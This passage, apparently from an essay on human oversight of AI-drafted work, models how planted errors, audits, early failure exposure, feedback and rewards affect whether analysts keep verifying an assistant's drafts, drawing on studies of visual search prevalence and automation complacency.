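Suppose the employer plants errors in 8% of drafts, bringing the total share with errors to about 10%. The average wait to catch one falls from 62.5 checks to 12.5, and the chance of catching nothing in the first seven checks falls from 89% to 56%. The naïve sampler would now check about 33% of drafts instead of 8%. To bring that above half, nearly one draft in five would have to contain an error. These figures also assume that catching a planted error feels rewarding, although it prevents no loss. The employer could give a small prize for each catch, which would be harder to earn through careless checking than a payment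 for opening the filing. The office would also need a reliable way to remove any planted errors she missed before sending the drafts out.

Research on visual search suggests that planted errors could also help people notice real ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 30% of targets when targets appeared on 1% of trials, compared with 7% when they appeared on half. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) showed that trained screeners also miss rare targets. They cite earlier laboratory work in which a burst of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced these misses.

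Part of the benefit may come from people learning about their misses. People may miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. With few targets to miss, they can keep the two numbers equal only by missing a larger share. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, researchers misled participants about how many targets they had missed, and detection improved. Planted errors could achieve this without deception, because analysts would be told only about errors they had really missed.

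However, the participants in these experiments had to look at every picture. They could stop looking early but could not accept a picture unseen, whereas an analyst can accept a draft unread. The experiments therefore support using plants to improve detection among people who already check, but they don't test whether plants persuade people to start checking. Lijo planted errors in AI-written briefs to measure how well an AI model found them, not to keep people checking.

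More vigilance may bring more false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically report fewer of the real ones and also fewer that aren't there. Planting errors would probably increase both. Suppose plants raise the analyst's detection rate from 60% to 80% but lead her to query another 2% of correct drafts. The extra detection saves 0.4 per draft. If each mistaken query takes 10 to sort out, the false alarms lose 0.2 per draft and the plants still help, but at 20 per query the benefit disappears. The analyst does have one advantage over an airport screener, which is that she can usually tell quickly from the filing whether she was right to worry.

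She may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If they are all altered digits in revenue figures, she can earn her prizes by checking only revenue. The LVOC model predicts this, since checking would be rewarded only when that feature was present. The planted errors would therefore have to resemble the assistant's real ones, which somebody would have to collect first.

### Revealing the errors that got through

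Random audits reveal real errors of this kind. A second person thoroughly checks some of the drafts that analysts accepted, then tells the analysts what they missed. If analysts now notice only 10% of the errors they let through, audits could in principle raise that share above 62.5%, the point at which checking starts to look worthwhile.

The effort that audits take is a serious objection to them. Even if the auditors found every error, they would have to re-check 58% of her accepted drafts to raise her noticing rate to 62.5%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.58 ≈ 0.625. If an audit takes only as much effort as an ordinary check, they would use about 583 units of effort per thousand drafts. Checking every draft gains only 600 units over accepting every draft, so auditing would cancel nearly all of that benefit.

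A stiff penalty would allow the employer to audit less. If 5% of drafts were audited, a penalty of about 1,050 for each escaped error would make checking worthwhile on average. But an analyst who accepted everything would incur it on only one draft in a thousand, or once every four years. An analyst who calculates the average would respond to the penalty, but one who relies on a few recent mornings would ignore it, just as she ignores the errors themselves. Under the learning account, mild, frequent consequences should therefore work better, such as a reminder after each draft she sends without opening the filing.

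Telling people promptly about every error helped them resist the unreliable advisors in Jones and colleagues' study, but it did not stop checking from declining in the study of hidden charges, where losses were rare. This feedback can correct an analyst's impression that accepting advice is harmless, but she will still find nothing wrong in most of her checks.

Smaller audits are still useful because the employer can use a rough estimate of the error rate to judge whether checking is worth paying for at all.

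### Letting people see failures early

Since warnings lose influence after safe experience, an employer might let analysts encounter the assistant's errors during training. The missed alarms in Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation made students monitor the system more closely but did not make them more careful about the aid's diagnoses. In a study of 24 people, the same laboratory found that training in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses made participants verify its advice more thoroughly (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008). *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of those participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 75% in the experiment with missed alarms.

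These were separate experiments, so the gap between 21% and 75% may have other causes. But Bahner and colleagues report that training with wrong diagnoses did not make people watch the system more closely while the aid reported no problem. People learned to check for the kind of failure they had experienced. An analyst's training should therefore include a range of errors from the sort of briefs she will handle.

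Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the effect of one failure lasts. They trained 88 engineering students on a similar simulation and warned all of them to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure looked up 97.4% of the information needed to verify them, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference did not fade significantly over the two hours. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

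The early failure also lowered the students' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking as thoroughly as before. This is evidence against the idea that checking depends only on trust, but it isn't decisive, because their trust never quite reached the level of the other group. The experiment may also have been too short for checking to decline. In the running example, an analyst with a learning rate of 0.1 keeps checking for 22 correct drafts after a costly error, and the students saw only 20 correct diagnoses.

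The results from students who had seen no early failure give little support to the idea that good experience quickly makes people careless. Six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did after twenty. They also kept looking up most of what they needed. Checking took a few clicks and they had just spent hours learning how to do it, so they had less reason to stop checking than an analyst with a long filing to check.

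Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked up all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five apparently gave it little attention. Nobody paid them per check, so people can check inattentively even without a bonus for doing so. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent such errors altogether, but Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a failure can make them much less common.

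### Feedback on how people use an assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward with another kind of feedback among users of an AI assistant. The experiment studied whether people do the work themselves or ask for the answer, and did not measure checking. The 704 participants practised on ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, a control group had no assistant, while the others could ask one for guidance, an intermediate result or the complete answer.

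After each problem, one group received comments on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice, along with a suggestion about what to notice next. The comments didn't tell them how much help to ask for. In another group, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group received both the comments and the points, and the fourth had the assistant with neither.

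| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | People who used the assistant at all | Correct answers on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 69% | 62% |
| Comments | 13% | 67% | 67% |
| Reward | 15% | 61% | 58% |
| Comments and reward | 10% | 53% | 64% |

With the groups combined, the comments roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Both effects only just passed one-sided significance tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction, and the likely range for the improvement in test answers includes no effect. The comments seem to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for complete answers on consecutive problems. People who had just asked for one did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with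 comments and 70% without them.

The reward did not significantly change either result, but it made people use the assistant less overall. Roth and colleagues found that a small bonus had a large effect, but their points were worth a little money, unlike those of Maier and colleagues. Maier and colleagues' participants also asked for complete answers on fewer than one problem in five even without an intervention, which left little room for improvement. The reward may have discouraged them from asking for useful guidance too, though the drop in such requests was not statistically clear.

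Similar comments for an analyst might mention that she sent the last six drafts without opening a filing. They would be frequent and require little effort, as the learning account recommends, but we can only guess how they would affect her checking. The assistant in Maier and colleagues' experiment had given only correct figures in the researchers' trials, so participants had little reason to look for errors. The comments in that experiment were also about what people were learning, and an analyst may care more about finishing the brief than about practising her skills.

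### When the reward ends

An employer may not want to pay for checks indefinitely. Suppose a payment of 1.2 has left the analyst 0.2 ahead on every check, and she counts no benefit from catching errors. Once the payment stops, each check is worth −1 to her again. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate of a check's value drops below zero after two unpaid checks.

The naïve sampler would keep checking for longer. After 100 paid mornings and 20 unpaid ones, most of the mornings she recalls would still be paid ones, so she would check about six drafts in ten. But if people mainly recall mornings that resemble the present one, they would stop sooner, because the paid mornings would be less relevant once the payment ended.

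The nursing-home result shows that people can keep up a behaviour for at least four weeks while it saves them time, but not whether they continue once it stops saving time. Roth and colleagues' study could help test this, because half the participants did the round with the bonus first. Comparing the two orders could show how quickly checking fell after the bonus ended, at least for checks that take a single click. An office could run a longer test by ending the payment for a randomly chosen half of its analysts and logging how often, and how thoroughly, both halves compare drafts with the filings over the following months.
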